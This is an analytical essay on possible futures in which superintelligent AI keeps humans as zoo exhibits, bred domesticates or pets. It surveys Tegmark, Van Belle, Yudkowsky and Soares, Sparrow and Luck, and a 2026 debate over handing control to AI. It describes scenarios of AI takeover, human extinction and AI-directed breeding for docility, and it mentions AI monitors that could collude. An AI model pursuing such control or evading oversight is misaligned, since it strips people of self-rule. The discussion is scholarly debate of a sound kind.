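In *Life 3.0*, Tegmark (2017) describes twelve futures that might follow the race to build very advanced AI. In one of them, an all-powerful AI keeps some humans alive, and they feel like zoo animals and sometimes lament their fate. Tegmark suggests that the AI might want "at least a minimal breeding population" as an entertaining curiosity, much as people keep pandas in zoos and vintage computers in museums. Running the zoo would take almost none of the AI's resources.

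An AI could keep 90 per cent of human genetic variation for 200 years, the target once proposed for zoos, with an effective population of about 40. If the effective size were a third of the headcount, the AI would need about 120 of today's eight billion people.

These people would get food, safety and enough stimulation to make them interesting to watch. Tegmark argues that zoos are designed to make humans happy, not pandas, so people kept by an AI should expect less fulfilling lives than it could give them. This is a little unfair to the best zoos, which also try to improve the animals' lives. But a keeper that wanted only an interesting exhibit would have no reason to improve people's lives beyond what the exhibit required.

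Tegmark also describes another route to the zoo, in which programmers design a friendly AI to keep at least a billion humans safe and happy. As it becomes more powerful, it confines them to a "happiness factory", where it keeps them fed and healthy and entertains them with virtual reality and recreational drugs. This satisfies its instructions and leaves it the rest of the Earth and the universe to use for other things. The AI keeps humans because it was instructed to, rather than for amusement, and it provides no autonomy because its instructions mention only safety and happiness. If welfare is only how a life feels, as Browning and Veit define it for animals, these people might have a great deal of it.

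Two of Tegmark's other AIs care more about the people they control. He compares all three using the psychologist Abraham Maslow's hierarchy of needs, which runs from food and safety at the bottom to meaning and purpose near the top.

| | Zookeeper | Benevolent dictator | Protector god |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the AI aims at | Humans who are interesting to watch | Human happiness, using a detailed model of what people value | Human happiness, while people still feel in control |
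| What people get | Food, safety and some stimulation | Freedom from poverty and disease, and a choice of districts with different ways of life | A sense of purpose, and help that they mistake for luck |
| What they lack | A fulfilling life | A say in how the AI rules them, and real challenges | The AI's best technology, and the knowledge that it is guiding them |

The benevolent dictator gives people far more than the zookeeper does, but Tegmark calls Earth under its rule "a highly enriched zoo environment" too. Everyone there wears a bracelet through which the AI can watch, sedate or kill them. The main difference is that the dictator enriches people's lives for their sake, while the zookeeper does it because it enjoys watching them.

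The protector god hides so well that many people doubt it exists. Tegmark suggests that in the 1930s it might have arranged for Hitler to die of a stroke. It lets some preventable suffering happen so that nobody notices its interventions. It mostly leaves people to make their own decisions, but it undertakes to protect their *feeling* of control, which they can have even when another mind is directing their future.

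### What people say they want

The Future of Life Institute, which Tegmark co-founded, ran an online survey to accompany the book. *Superintelligence survey* (Tegmark, 2017) covers the first 14,866 people to take it. They said which of the twelve futures they preferred, whether they wanted superintelligence at all, who should control it, whether an AI helper should be conscious and whether life should spread into space. The institute posted a running breakdown of the answers.

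Anyone could take part, and the page inviting people also promoted the book, so the respondents were probably more interested in AI than most people. The breakdown is therefore poor evidence of what the public wants. A larger sample recruited in the same way would have the same problem.

The descriptions of the futures may also have influenced the answers. The survey page linked to one-line summaries in *AI Aftermath Scenarios* (Conn 2017), in which the zookeeper's humans "lament their fate", while most people under the benevolent dictator "view this as a good thing". Anyone who relied on the summaries learned what the inhabitants thought of each future before giving their own opinion. Respondents might have liked the dictatorship less if they had been told only that an AI ran society, watched everyone and enforced strict rules.

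Asking people which future they prefer cannot show whether they would choose the zoo over extinction, because hardly anyone would name the zoo as their favourite. Tegmark offers it as an improvement for readers who want some humans to survive "no matter what". He contrasts it with a future in which AI descendants replace humanity after treating the last generations so well that they feel fortunate. He found no consensus among his friends and colleagues about any of the futures, and people who liked one usually disliked something about it.

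In *Moral Attitudes of Sentient ASI towards Humanity and Implications for AGI Development*, Jean-Paul Van Belle of the University of Cape Town rates most of Tegmark's futures from a human point of view. He calls the protector god "very good", the benevolent dictator "good", the zookeeper "very bad" and a conqueror that kills everyone "horrible". He also rates the AI descendants "good", which would put a gentle extinction well above life in a zoo. But he describes the descendants as children who look after their human parents and does not mention that the parents die out, so he may not have intended that comparison.

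### Reasons for keeping humans

Van Belle also proposes eight principles that a sentient superintelligence might apply to humans. He states how confident he is in each, but acknowledges having no empirical evidence for them. Some are moral, while others would give an AI a practical reason to keep people.

An AI might keep humans out of curiosity. It could behave like a field biologist and leave people alone, because interfering would spoil what it wanted to observe, but it might withhold help for the same reason. From 1932 to 1972, the US Public Health Service studied about 400 Black men with syphilis around Tuskegee, Alabama, to see how the disease developed. It kept treatment from them even after penicillin had become the standard cure. A more experimental AI might want groups of similar people in controlled conditions. In both cases, it would lose its reason to keep them once it had learned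 what it wanted to know.

Van Belle thinks AIs may be most interested in what it is like to be human, including the capacity to love, suffer heartbreak, enjoy a meal or appreciate a sunset. He concludes that people should try to live deeper and better lives, which would be good for them and make them more valuable to an AI. The advice is harmless, but the prospect behind it is not very reassuring, because a keeper that valued human heartbreak would have a reason to cause it.

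If the AI wanted a historical record, it would try to stop people from changing. George Catlin's plan for a park of Native Americans in traditional dress had this flaw. If a community took up a new religion or invented a new kind of music, such a keeper would see the change as damage to the record.

The AI might not need living people for its records either. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and Nate Soares, its president, argue this in *Won't AI find us fascinating or historically important?*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They suggest that an AI might preserve human brains "in amber" or store a digital file of how people's atoms were arranged. It might also occasionally run copies of people in a controlled setting. Storing such a file would not be cruel in itself, but it would not keep anyone alive.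 The copies, if they were conscious, could be far worse off than zoo animals, since their keeper could stop them, alter them or make them live through the same day again.

Van Belle is highly confident in what he calls the insurance principle, that advanced minds would protect other species in case those species have qualities that would otherwise be lost. Humans would be especially useful if a mind without a biological body could not have certain experiences. The principle is close to Loftin's defence of captive breeding, that it keeps future options open. An AI that doesn't know which human quality it will need should keep many kinds of people and avoid changing them. However, people usually want to spend little on insurance, and an AI might likewise want to use few resources on keeping humans. A few thousand might be enough, or even frozen cells if the AI cared only about human biology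 and could grow people from them later.

An AI that kept humans for amusement would probably treat them worst. If it had the tastes of the visitors in Ludwig's study of the Buffalo zoo, it might encourage people to have babies, beg and quarrel. Van Belle warns against assuming that an AI would admire what humans admire in themselves. People have valued rhinoceroses for their horns and sperm whales for ambergris, a waxy substance from their gut used in perfume. Similarly, he suggests, AIs might value humans only as the butt of their jokes.

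Only a moral motive would lead an AI to keep people for their own sake, but not every moral principle would make it a good keeper. Van Belle is highly confident in a precautionary principle, by which an AI would protect any being that might be able to suffer. He mentions the 2022 British law that recognises lobsters and octopuses as sentient, though people still catch, kill and eat lobsters. He is equally confident that AIs would give less sentient species fewer rights and resources than their own kind. An AI that held both principles could confine humans in comfort and believe it was acting morally.

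Van Belle's most original proposal is "recurprocity", a combination of recursion and reciprocity. An AI might treat humans well because it hopes that its more powerful successor will treat it well. This gives the AI a better reason to respect people's freedom, since few powerful agents would want a successor to put them in a cage. But kindness to humans cannot bind a successor that does not yet exist. The AI might also treat people as it would wish to be treated, which could be wrong for them. An AI that wanted only a secure power supply and protection from damage might think that keeping people in a well-run zoo followed the golden rule.

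Van Belle also imagines a more hopeful kind of "zoo", or Garden of Eden. It could be a playpark on Earth or on stations in space, and the AI might offer people there a virtual fantasy world, which they could leave if they changed their minds. He does not say whether they could also leave the park. He imagines it for "hopefully all, or at least all 'good' humans". This fits his expectation that AIs would judge people individually rather than condemn the whole species, but it would let the keeper decide who was good, and he does not say what would happen to everyone else.

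### Would an AI keep humans at all?

Yudkowsky and Soares think an AI probably would not keep humans because it found them interesting. They argue that an AI can learn about the world without feeling anything like curiosity, just as a chess program can win without a drive to win. Even an AI that did value interesting things, they say, could almost certainly make something more interesting than humans from the same matter and energy. They add that if an AI did find something like humans the most fascinating thing possible, the result would probably be horrible.

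The chess comparison shows that an AI doesn't need curiosity, but it doesn't show that an AI would lack it. Companies train AI systems on vast amounts of human writing, which might give the systems something like human interests. The second argument is strong if an AI puts all its resources to the best possible use by its own standards. Humans don't behave this way. They preserve steam engines and rare beetles even though they could spend the money on things that most of them find more interesting. An AI with many mild preferences might likewise keep humans, even if it had better uses for the resources.

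The third argument seems right about a keeper with strong, narrow tastes, which would go on altering people to suit those tastes better. It is less convincing for a keeper with only a mild interest in people, which might not bother to change them. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that an AI could value everything humans need to flourish, but they think such values are a tiny fraction of those an AI could have.

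In the most plausible story they can think of where humans go on living, the AI keeps records of the people it has killed and sells a copy of those records to a distant alien civilisation. The aliens then run the people as digital copies for their own purposes. The copies in this "alien zoo" could debate whether "everyone died" was true.

Paul Christiano, a researcher who worked on training AI systems to follow human preferences, is somewhat less pessimistic. In a 2023 exchange with Soares, he argued that AIs might well be slightly kind. Humans care a little about weaker creatures and would devote far more than a millionth of their resources to protecting the preferences of weak agents. If AIs cared even that much, he thought, they might spare humanity, because doing so would take such a small share of a very powerful AI's resources. The Earth receives about one part in two billion of the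 sun's light, so an AI that used all of the sun's output and gave humans a millionth of it would be giving them roughly 2,000 times what reaches the Earth now.

Yudkowsky replied in 2024 that being able to afford a gift is no reason to give it, and that billionaires do not hand out small sums to everyone who asks. This is a good answer to anyone who argues only that keeping humans alive would take few resources, but Christiano also supposes that the AI cares slightly about them. However, that slight care would have to compete with the AI's other aims. Most people wish animals well, for example, but humanity spends far more on eating animals than on protecting them.

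Christiano did not expect kindness to make a takeover safe. In April 2023 he put the chance of an AI takeover at 22 per cent, and the chance that most humans would die because of one at 11 per cent. He was describing kindness towards people's actual preferences, and an AI with that concern would be more likely to leave survivors alone on a reserve than to put them on show.

### From wolves to dogs

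A keeper that likes only some things about humans could also breed people to have more of them. The post *Are we the Wolves now?*, on an online forum, compares this to how humans turned wolves into dogs. It lists four kinds of trait that an AI might favour:

- obedience and predictability
- mental skills suited to particular tasks, which might divide humanity into castes
- a calm temperament, without deep dissatisfaction
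- bodies that resist disease or need fewer resources

An AI might start gently, by encouraging certain couples to meet or offering genetic changes that prevent disease. Later it could use gene editing and artificial wombs to design people directly. Zoo animals adapt to captivity even when nobody intends it, but deliberate selection can change animals much faster. In 1959 the Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev began breeding silver foxes, choosing only the tamest as parents. By the tenth generation 18 per cent of the pups eagerly sought human contact, and in later decades most pups did. The foxes may have had a head start, since their ancestors had lived on fur farms for many generations.

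Breeders estimate the effect of selection with a simple equation:

R = h²S

*R* is the change in a trait's average from one generation to the next, and *S* is how far the chosen parents are above the average of their own generation. The heritability, *h*², is the share of the variation in the trait that parents reliably pass on. If an AI let only the most docile 38 per cent of people have children, those parents would be about one standard deviation above average. If the heritability of docility were 0.3, a plausible figure for a personality trait, the average would rise by 0.3 standard deviations in each generation. After seven generations, or about 175 years, the average person would be more docile than 98 per cent of people today. This breeding would not require any gene editing, though the calculation assumes that the heritability and the variation stay the same.

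Readers of the post pointed out that an AI could also shape people's behaviour by rewarding and punishing them, without waiting to breed new generations. A keeper might use both methods.

*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and three colleagues, has two endings. In one, AI kills humanity in 2030 and stores people's genomes and some brain scans. It later engineers human-like creatures that are "to humans what corgis are to wolves". They sit all day in office-like surroundings, reading reports of what the AI is doing and excitedly approving of it. The AI makes them because their approval satisfies some of its drives.

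This ending is fiction, but it illustrates what Yudkowsky and Soares mean by a horrible result. Developers train AI systems partly by rewarding answers that people approve of. If an AI came to value approval for its own sake, real humans would be an unreliable source of it, because they complain, get bored and change their minds. Creatures bred to be pleased would be a much better source. They might be happy and would have some human traits, but they would lack the judgement that makes human approval worth having.

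The post asks whether selective breeding would be bad if it produced healthy, intelligent people who suffered less than people do today. It says the objection from autonomy has emotional appeal but is harder to defend logically. The objection is easy to defend for the first generation, because the AI would decide who could have children and with whom. It is harder to defend for their descendants, who would owe their existence to the breeding programme, as condor chicks do, and might be content. But Kavka's example of a child conceived to be a slave suggests that it can be wrong to create someone for their obedience. If an AI bred people to accept their situation, their acceptance would not be evidence that it had treated them well.

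Dogs also show what can happen when keepers breed for their own tastes. Because people like flat faces, breeders have given pugs and bulldogs skulls so short that many of the dogs struggle to breathe. Their owners love them, and most would be upset to hear the breeding called cruel.

Judged only by numbers, domestication has been a success. Many zoologists class dogs as a subspecies of the grey wolf, and the world has at least 700 million dogs but only about a quarter of a million wild wolves. An AI that bred billions of cheerful, obedient descendants of humans could claim the same success. The post ends by asking whether a few wolf packs would survive in the wild. Real wolves survived mainly where people didn't make the effort to kill them all, and they have returned to parts of Europe and North America because some people came to like wolves as they are. An AI that liked only the traits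 it had bred into its humans would have no such reason to leave any others alone.

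## Pets of a kind AI: whether benevolent rule leaves humans free

An AI might care about people for their own sake and not just for a few traits that it enjoys. Steve Wozniak, a co-founder of Apple, said in 2015 that people would want to be "the family pet", with someone always taking care of them (quoted in Luck 2024, *Freedom, AI and God*). Many pet dogs eat well, see a vet when they are ill and sleep on the sofa. Their owners could also give them away or have them put down, though most never would. This probably doesn't trouble the dogs, since most animals, as Browning and Veit suspect, have no concept of freedom. People, however, would know that their keeper had this power over them. Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, argues that this power would make them slaves even if the keeper never used it.

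### Freedom as having no master

Sparrow takes his idea of freedom from the philosopher Philip Pettit, who revived a tradition called republicanism. In this tradition, which goes back to ancient Rome, a free person is someone without a master.

Suppose Ann and Beth each rent a room. Both landlords are pleasant, and neither has ever raised the rent or come in without knocking. Beth has an enforceable lease, but Ann has none, so her landlord can evict her tomorrow without a reason. On one common view, the two are equally free because nobody is stopping either from doing anything. The philosopher Isaiah Berlin called this kind of freedom negative liberty. Pettit would say that Ann is less free, because she is left alone only while her landlord happens to be good-natured, and she will hesitate to complain about problems such as damp.

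Pettit calls Ann's position domination. He says one party dominates another to the extent that it can interfere arbitrarily in choices the other is in a position to make. In his earlier work, interference is arbitrary if nothing forces it to follow the interests of the people affected, as they themselves see those interests. He later defined arbitrary interference as interference that the people affected do not control.

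Someone can therefore suffer domination without interference, as Ann does, or interference without domination. A tax collector takes Beth's money whether she likes it or not. But if she lives in a working democracy, she can challenge the bill, campaign against the tax and help to vote out the government, so the tax collector does not dominate her. By contrast, a horse whose rider lets the reins hang loose goes where it pleases, but Pettit does not count it as free, because the rider can pull on the reins at any moment.

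### Why kindness is not enough

Luck breaks Sparrow's argument into numbered steps. Slightly rearranged, they are:

1. People should want to be free.
2. To be free is to have no master, so people should not want anything to dominate them.
3. Whatever can interfere in people's choices without their control dominates them.
4. A friendly superintelligence could interfere in this way.
5. Therefore people should not want a friendly superintelligence to exist.

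Few people would dispute the first step, and the next two come from Pettit. Sparrow has to answer objections to the fourth, since "friendly" seems to mean that the AI would not misuse its power.

One objection is that a friendly AI would interfere only when doing so served people's interests, so its interference would not be arbitrary. Sparrow replies that a benevolent dictator is still a dictator. The AI would judge what was good for people, and they could not reject its judgement. Ann's landlord might likewise evict her because he sincerely believed she would be better off living with her parents.

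Stuart Russell has suggested a more modest role for AI, in which people decide what they want and the machine works out how to achieve it. Sparrow accepts that AI can often help in this way. But he thinks a free people needs a government that is "hostage to reason", meaning that it listens to their arguments and that they can stop it, as a last resort by overthrowing it, if its own arguments fail to convince them. Most writers on superintelligence assume that it could defeat any human attempt to limit its power, in which case it would listen to people only as long as it chose to.

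Suppose the AI's makers could guarantee that it would never want to harm anyone. Sparrow admits that this case strains republican ideas about liberty. He still counts it as domination, because the AI could harm people if it wanted to, and Pettit's definition depends on that capacity.

Pettit also offers a rough test of freedom, which is whether people can look one another in the eye without fear or flattery. Sparrow expects humans to fail it. They would try to please the AI, as cats and dogs please the people who feed them, and would find it hard to make plans while wondering how it might react. This seems likely in the early years of its rule. Later generations might trust the AI completely and never flatter it. But by Sparrow's reasoning it would still dominate them, so the test is better at detecting fear than domination.

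Thomas Simpson raised a more general objection to Pettit in 2017. He argued that every individual is at the mercy of everyone else, because enough people acting together could always do what they liked to one person, whatever the law said. If the capacity to interfere makes someone a master, nobody has ever been free. Pettit's defenders can reply that a mob or an army has to be assembled first, and that each member can refuse to join. Even Stalin needed guards, clerks and train drivers, but an AI with enough machines under its control would need no human cooperation, so people could not resist it by going on strike or refusing orders.

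Sparrow concludes that the danger of losing our freedom is a strong reason to stop research that might lead to superintelligence. He allows that people might have to agree to become an AI's pets in some circumstances, but thinks they should see this as a threat. He also suspects that many writers on friendly AI overlook domination because their funding comes from rich technology companies and investors, who already have a lot of power over other people. He may be right about some of them, but their funding has no bearing on whether a kind AI would dominate anyone.

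### Whether God would be a master too

Luck replies by putting God in the place of the AI. A God who could interfere in people's choices without being under their control would dominate them on Pettit's definition, however good God was. People could not overthrow God or meet God as an equal. So anyone who accepts Sparrow's argument should also hope that God does not exist. Luck thinks this will surprise many republicans, and that those who want God to exist must reject one of the argument's premises.

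Luck has two good reasons for the comparison. Philosophers have been thinking about beings far more powerful than humans for well over a thousand years. Pettit also once wondered whether only "god-like" or "machine-like" creatures could run the kind of state he recommends, because humans are so easily corrupted.

Some people accept the conclusion about God. The philosopher Thomas Nagel wrote in 1997 that he hoped there was no God. The journalist Christopher Hitchens compared heaven to North Korea and objected to God for much the same reason Sparrow objects to a friendly AI. Luck's argument can't persuade people who hold these views, but it is a fair challenge to everyone else.

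Luck's own answer is to change the first premise and say that we should want "optimal freedom", which is as much freedom as possible under a ruler that can still intervene when that is right. Luck imagines a future in which AI technology has made humans rich, decadent and so afraid of losing what they have that they decide to attack every alien civilisation that might one day threaten them. Most people would agree that an AI able to overrule these humans and stop the massacre would be better than one that could never act against human interests and so would let it happen.

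The example is persuasive, but it doesn't justify rule by an AI. The AI in it stops humans from slaughtering others, as police officers do, but doesn't manage anyone's life for their own good. Someone could want an AI to have only that power and still object to one that chose where they lived.

Luck also mentions parents. The philosopher Anca Gheaus argues that parents cannot bring up children properly without some power to dominate them, and that they should use the least dominating arrangement they can. Luck admits that children are vulnerable in ways that adults are not, and uses the example only to show that domination is sometimes acceptable. Parents' power also ends when children grow up, and a good upbringing aims to make it unnecessary, whereas a superintelligence would probably keep getting further ahead of the people in its care.

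The comparison with God is weakest on trust. Luck uses the philosopher Richard Swinburne's definition of God as all-powerful, all-knowing and free of any irrational influence. Such a being always knows what is best and does it, so its goodness follows from its nature. An AI's goodness would depend on its training. Engineers would have to judge it from the AI's behaviour and whatever they could find out about its workings, so one can sensibly wish that a perfect being existed without wanting a company to try to make one.

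Another difference between God and the AI is that people would have to decide to build the AI and choose what it valued. Until it was finished, they would have enormous power over everyone else. An AI that ran a country would also set budgets and settle disputes every day, while Luck's God might never intervene in the world.

Luck does not deny that rule by a friendly AI would make people less free, but disagrees with Sparrow about how much that loss matters. Luck does not claim, and is not especially confident, that such an AI would be fit to rule. Luck is right that freedom from domination cannot outweigh everything else, but the idea of optimal freedom leaves the AI to judge when it is right to intervene. The US Fish and Wildlife Service was in a similar position when it decided for itself whether it had met its conditions for releasing the condors.

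### Limits that people could enforce

Sparrow thinks people could remain free only if the AI were unable to act against their interests, presumably because its design prevented it from ever wanting to. He doubts that something with such fixed desires would count as an agent, or as truly intelligent. Luck answers this well by pointing out that most people cannot bring themselves to want to torture a child for fun, and nobody thinks they are less intelligent for it.

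Sparrow's other doubts are harder to answer. People may not be able to set a superintelligence's desires permanently. If they could, they might make a small mistake, and the AI would then pursue a wrong idea of their interests forever. Even an accurate idea could go out of date. Most Europeans in 1700 thought religious conformity was essential to a good society, and a machine that had permanently adopted their values would still be enforcing it today.

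Fixing the AI's desires also fails Pettit's later standard, which requires that people control the power over them. Someone born a century after the engineers finished their work would be protected from changes in the AI's desires, but would live under rules that no living person had chosen or could change.

A limit that people could enforce and revise would be better. Many democracies let unelected experts set interest rates without following public opinion from month to month. These experts dominate people little, if at all, because a legislature can change their instructions or abolish the central bank. An AI could hold power on the same terms, with a fixed period of office, published reasons, courts that could reverse its decisions and a way for people to dismiss it. If those arrangements worked, the fourth step of Sparrow's argument would be false, because people would control the AI's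 interference.

Safeguards might not work against an AI much cleverer than its supervisors. *Being Against Handoverism* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes a proposal by the computer scientist Boaz Barak to keep people in charge by using trustworthy AI systems to monitor others and stay ahead of any that are dangerous. Barak thinks the present course will end in a quick loss of control. His plan would need a limit on how fast AI improves, and he does not know a good way to set or implement one. People would also depend heavily on the monitoring systems. If those systems conspired, or simply agreed with one another, the outcome would depend on their intentions.

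The power to dismiss an AI is also useless if people depend on the AI too much to use it, as Minsky thought might happen once computers ran the economy. To keep that power usable, people would have to maintain ways of growing food, running hospitals and deciding legal cases without the AI. This would be expensive, and it would look like a waste of money as long as the AI behaved well.

Pettit treats domination as a matter of degree, so an imperfect limit still has some value. Ann would be better off with a month's notice than with none. Sparrow tends to write as though people would be either free or enslaved, which makes it easy to overlook arrangements that would leave them partly in control.

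### The handover dispute of late 2026

Sparrow's opponents were mostly people who hoped to make AI friendly and gave little thought to who would be in charge afterwards. By November 2026 some writers were openly discussing a deliberate handover of control over humanity's future to AI, an idea critics had named "handoverism".

The best-known defence is "Against Against Handover", an essay by the blogger Scott Alexander, who helped write *AI 2027*. Alexander imagines that people have built a godlike AI and satisfied themselves that it fully shares their values. He would then prefer to let it choose a direction for itself and humanity, and suggests telling it to "please arrange the world as you see fit". Teslo (2026) quotes the passage in *Handing over humanity* and takes this to be Alexander's favourite of several versions of AI rule, the fifth, titled "God".

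Parekh (2026), in *AI*, lists five such visions: Kemalist AI, President Claude, Parliament of Angels, Night Watchman and God. The first name presumably alludes to the Turkish army, which regarded itself as the guardian of Kemal Atatürk's secular republic and overthrew elected governments in 1960 and 1980. Claude is an AI model made by Anthropic. A night-watchman state only protects people from force and fraud.

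An AI guardian modelled on the Turkish army would let people govern themselves until it disapproved of the result. Turkish voters under the generals were in much the same position as Ann. An AI night watchman would interfere far less, but people would be free only if they could stop it from taking on other duties. A president serves a limited term and can lose an election, so whether President Claude would be anyone's master depends on whether it would leave office when told to. People plainly give up control for good only in the last version, where they have to rely on the AI's goodness because nothing checks its power.

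Teslo considers the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* the most concrete account of a handover. The group, which also published *AI 2027*, describes *AI 2040* as a recommendation rather than a prediction, and as the "least bad plan" it knows of. In the scenario, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The extra ten years would be very useful for finding out whether an AI deserved trust, but they would not by themselves give anyone in Brazil or Nigeria a say in whether the handover happens.

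In an essay, the scientist and writer Teslo describes talking to someone who was building AI at a large company. He told her he would have preferred a different outcome to permanent rule by an AI, but he could see no other once superintelligence existed, and he thought nobody could now prevent it. He feared extinction more than AI rule. Teslo objects that a handover would turn people into "comfortably maintained inhabitants" of a civilisation whose direction they no longer decided. She asks what democracy would mean there, how anyone could establish that an AI was benevolent, and when most of humanity would get the chance to agree.

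It is unclear how many people want a handover. In *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, Williams (2026) reports Teslo's estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the AI safety community supports one. That is one newcomer's estimate of a community with no clear boundary. Her informant also shows that expecting a handover, or preferring it to extinction, is different from wanting one.

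In *Spitting in the Face of Glaude*, Jack Despain Zhou (2026) rejects Alexander's suggestion, writing "I do not consent." He was about to become a father and did not want his daughter to grow up in a future that somebody else had designed. He argues that no AI could carry out humanity's will, because humanity does not have one. Even a single person has competing desires, and groups are more divided. If an AI settled their conflicts for good, some people would lose permanently, and Zhou thinks they would be right to refuse.

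Zhou is right that a permanent settlement would be worse than an ordinary political defeat. The losers of an election can try again in a few years, and in the meantime the winners have some reason not to treat them too badly. He overstates when he says that no single power could ever be trusted to rule so many people who want different things, because an AI might see that people disagreed and let them. His stronger point is that their freedom to disagree would then depend on the AI's decision.

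Mowshowitz also dislikes handover, but he thinks every other plan for living with superintelligence is either worse or too unstable to last. The only exception he knows of is not building it. He thinks most AI companies know the public does not want a handover but have no alternative, so they talk vaguely about democracy and hope someone will think of an alternative. If he is right, Sparrow's conclusion holds even for people who value freedom much less than Sparrow does.

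### Amodei's denial

On 25 November the dispute reached Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic. In *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, Mills (2026) reported for the news site Axios that many people inside Anthropic thought humanity should give up some decision-making to superintelligent systems. Executives at competing companies had been saying the opposite. Sam Altman of OpenAI wanted people "to have the agency over the future", and Alexandr Wang of Meta said nobody should accept a handover of society to AI. Elon Musk repeated his long-held view that people would become like "pet Labradors".

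The report collected some of Amodei's earlier remarks. In February he told *The New York Times* that people would want to turn "life-critical, safety-critical cases" over to AI. In a 2024 essay he described one possible economy in which AI systems gave people resources for what the systems judged worth rewarding, perhaps based on human values. He also said that people would want to stay in charge in many cases even if they made worse decisions. An old company slide revealed in a lawsuit described Anthropic's vision as a "utopia ruled by god in a box".

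Amodei answered the same day. He called it absurd to suggest that he wanted people to "surrender human free will", and wrote that AI must be subject to "legitimate democratic processes", as Castro (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*, adds that he opposes letting AI govern but often favours letting it do particular jobs, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. He said society should never trade legitimacy or self-determination for efficiency or security. He also accused his rivals of repeating slogans about human control without doing anything different in their products.

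Not everyone believed Amodei's denial. Williams thinks it is reasonable to infer from Amodei's writing that he supports a handover, and says that other leaders of Anthropic have been much more explicit. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) points out that Amodei's reply did not address his earlier remarks. Lovely (2026), in *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy*, argues that Amodei cannot claim to support democratic control while building machines to replace people, since nobody voted for that and nobody would. But Mowshowitz found the denial consistent with all of Amodei's public statements that he knew of. He doubted that the slide, which dates from 2023, had been through full company approval. He also thought the report uncharitable, because everyone who uses an AI agent lets it make some decisions.

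The quotations in the Axios report do not show that Amodei wants AI to govern. Two of them concern particular jobs, such as medical care or research, and he offered the AI-run economy as only one possibility. But the AI-run economy does show how hard his distinction is to apply. Deciding who gets what is much of what governments do, and a future politician could call it a technical task, as many countries now describe setting interest rates. Amodei's distinction also does not answer Lovely's separate complaint, because a few companies are deciding whether to build AI, even if elected governments stay in charge of it once it exists.

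### Whether self-rule is only a service

Alexander's essay treats the state as a provider of services. On this view, people need a government that keeps them safe, settles disputes fairly and builds good roads, and they should want whichever one does this best. Replacing a parliament with a much more competent and honest AI would then be like switching to a better electricity company. Teslo and Zhou think people would lose something valuable even if every service improved. This is the main disagreement about handover, apart from whether anyone can make the AI safe.

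Many of the usual arguments for democracy do not help to settle whether humans would be free under a benevolent AI. The economist Amartya Sen observed that no major famine had occurred in a working democracy with a free press, because governments that must face voters and journalists have a strong reason to prevent one. This is an excellent reason to prefer democracy to human dictators, but not to a perfectly benevolent AI, which would prevent famines without that pressure.

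Hong Kong offers some evidence for both sides. Under British rule it became one of the richest places in Asia, with reliable courts and little corruption, at least from the 1970s on. Its people could not elect any of their legislators directly until 1991. Hundreds of thousands of people had moved there from mainland China, which suggests that they cared about safety and good government at least as much as about voting. But although the people of Hong Kong lived well under a fairly mild ruler, they had no power to decide who would rule them next. In 1984 Britain and China agreed, without giving them a vote, that the territory would be transferred to China in 1997. In 2020 the Chinese government imposed a security law, and many opposition politicians ended up in prison or abroad.

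A defender of AI rule can answer that a fully trustworthy AI would never hand people over to anyone worse. If so, Hong Kong shows only that self-rule is useful as insurance, which a perfect ruler would make unnecessary. Alexander's proposal does depend on knowing that the AI is fully aligned, but in practice people would have to decide with some doubt. The insurance would then be very valuable, because a mistake could be permanent.

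Self-rule may still have value even when there is no doubt about what people would decide. Suppose an AI could predict exactly what a town would decide after a long and fair debate about whether to tear down its old market hall, and carried out that decision without holding any meetings. The townspeople would get the outcome they would have chosen without having chosen it. They would not have had to persuade their neighbours or been persuaded by them, and nobody would have learned anything about running a town. Similarly, a student whose tutor handed her the very essay she would have written would have a good essay, but there would be little point in her being at university.

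Most people have very little part in governing now. A voter in a country of 50 million people will almost certainly never decide a national election, and many people do not vote. An AI that asked each of them about a local decision, such as what to do with a market hall, would be consulting them more than most governments do. Losing their part in government to such an AI would therefore be a smaller loss than talk of slavery suggests. But people who ignore politics for years sometimes join a campaign when the government closes their hospital or drafts their sons, and they can do this only because the government has to answer to somebody.

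People sometimes choose less self-rule than they could have. In 1995 about three quarters of those who voted in Bermuda chose to remain a British territory. They already ran most of their own affairs and could hold another referendum later. A people could reasonably lend power to an AI in the same way. A permanent handover is harder to defend, because it would bind people not yet born and those who, like Zhou, had refused. John Stuart Mill thought that even one adult should not be able to sell himself into slavery, since freedom "cannot require that he should be free not to be free".

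Self-rule therefore seems to be worth something for its own sake, but hardly worth human extinction. If the only choice were between extinction and rule by a kind AI, most people would sensibly choose the AI, and Sparrow allows for this. Teslo's informant believed these were the only options because nobody could stop superintelligence. Much of the case for handover depends on that belief, which is partly about what governments and companies are willing to do.

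### Domestication by degrees

People could also come to live under AI rule gradually, without anyone deciding that they should. In a 2026 lecture, Matt Jones described this as AI domesticating humans. The word fits because domestication can happen without a plan. Cats probably began to live with people because early farmers' grain stores attracted mice. The farmers tolerated the cats, and the cats that could bear to be near humans ate better. Today, many pet cats would have trouble feeding themselves.

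Humans might hand over their decisions in a similar way. Supporters of AI control told Mills that once driverless cars are clearly safer than human drivers, people ought to drive much less, if at all. That is hard to dispute, and the same reasoning may soon apply to reading X-rays, approving loans and sentencing criminals. Krook described how people would lose their own skills as they did so. No single step would amount to handing over control, and each would save money or lives, so a politician who opposed one would have to argue for worse medicine or more road deaths.

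Competition would make it difficult to hold back. Mowshowitz quotes roon, a pseudonymous OpenAI employee who thinks organisations do best by giving more and more of themselves to AI, whatever their original purpose. AI companies have gone furthest. Claude wrote more than 90 per cent of Anthropic's code in September 2026, according to The Straits Times, and is speeding up work on the next model. People at the company still decide what to build, so they have not yet lost control, but going back to writing the code themselves would be very slow and expensive.

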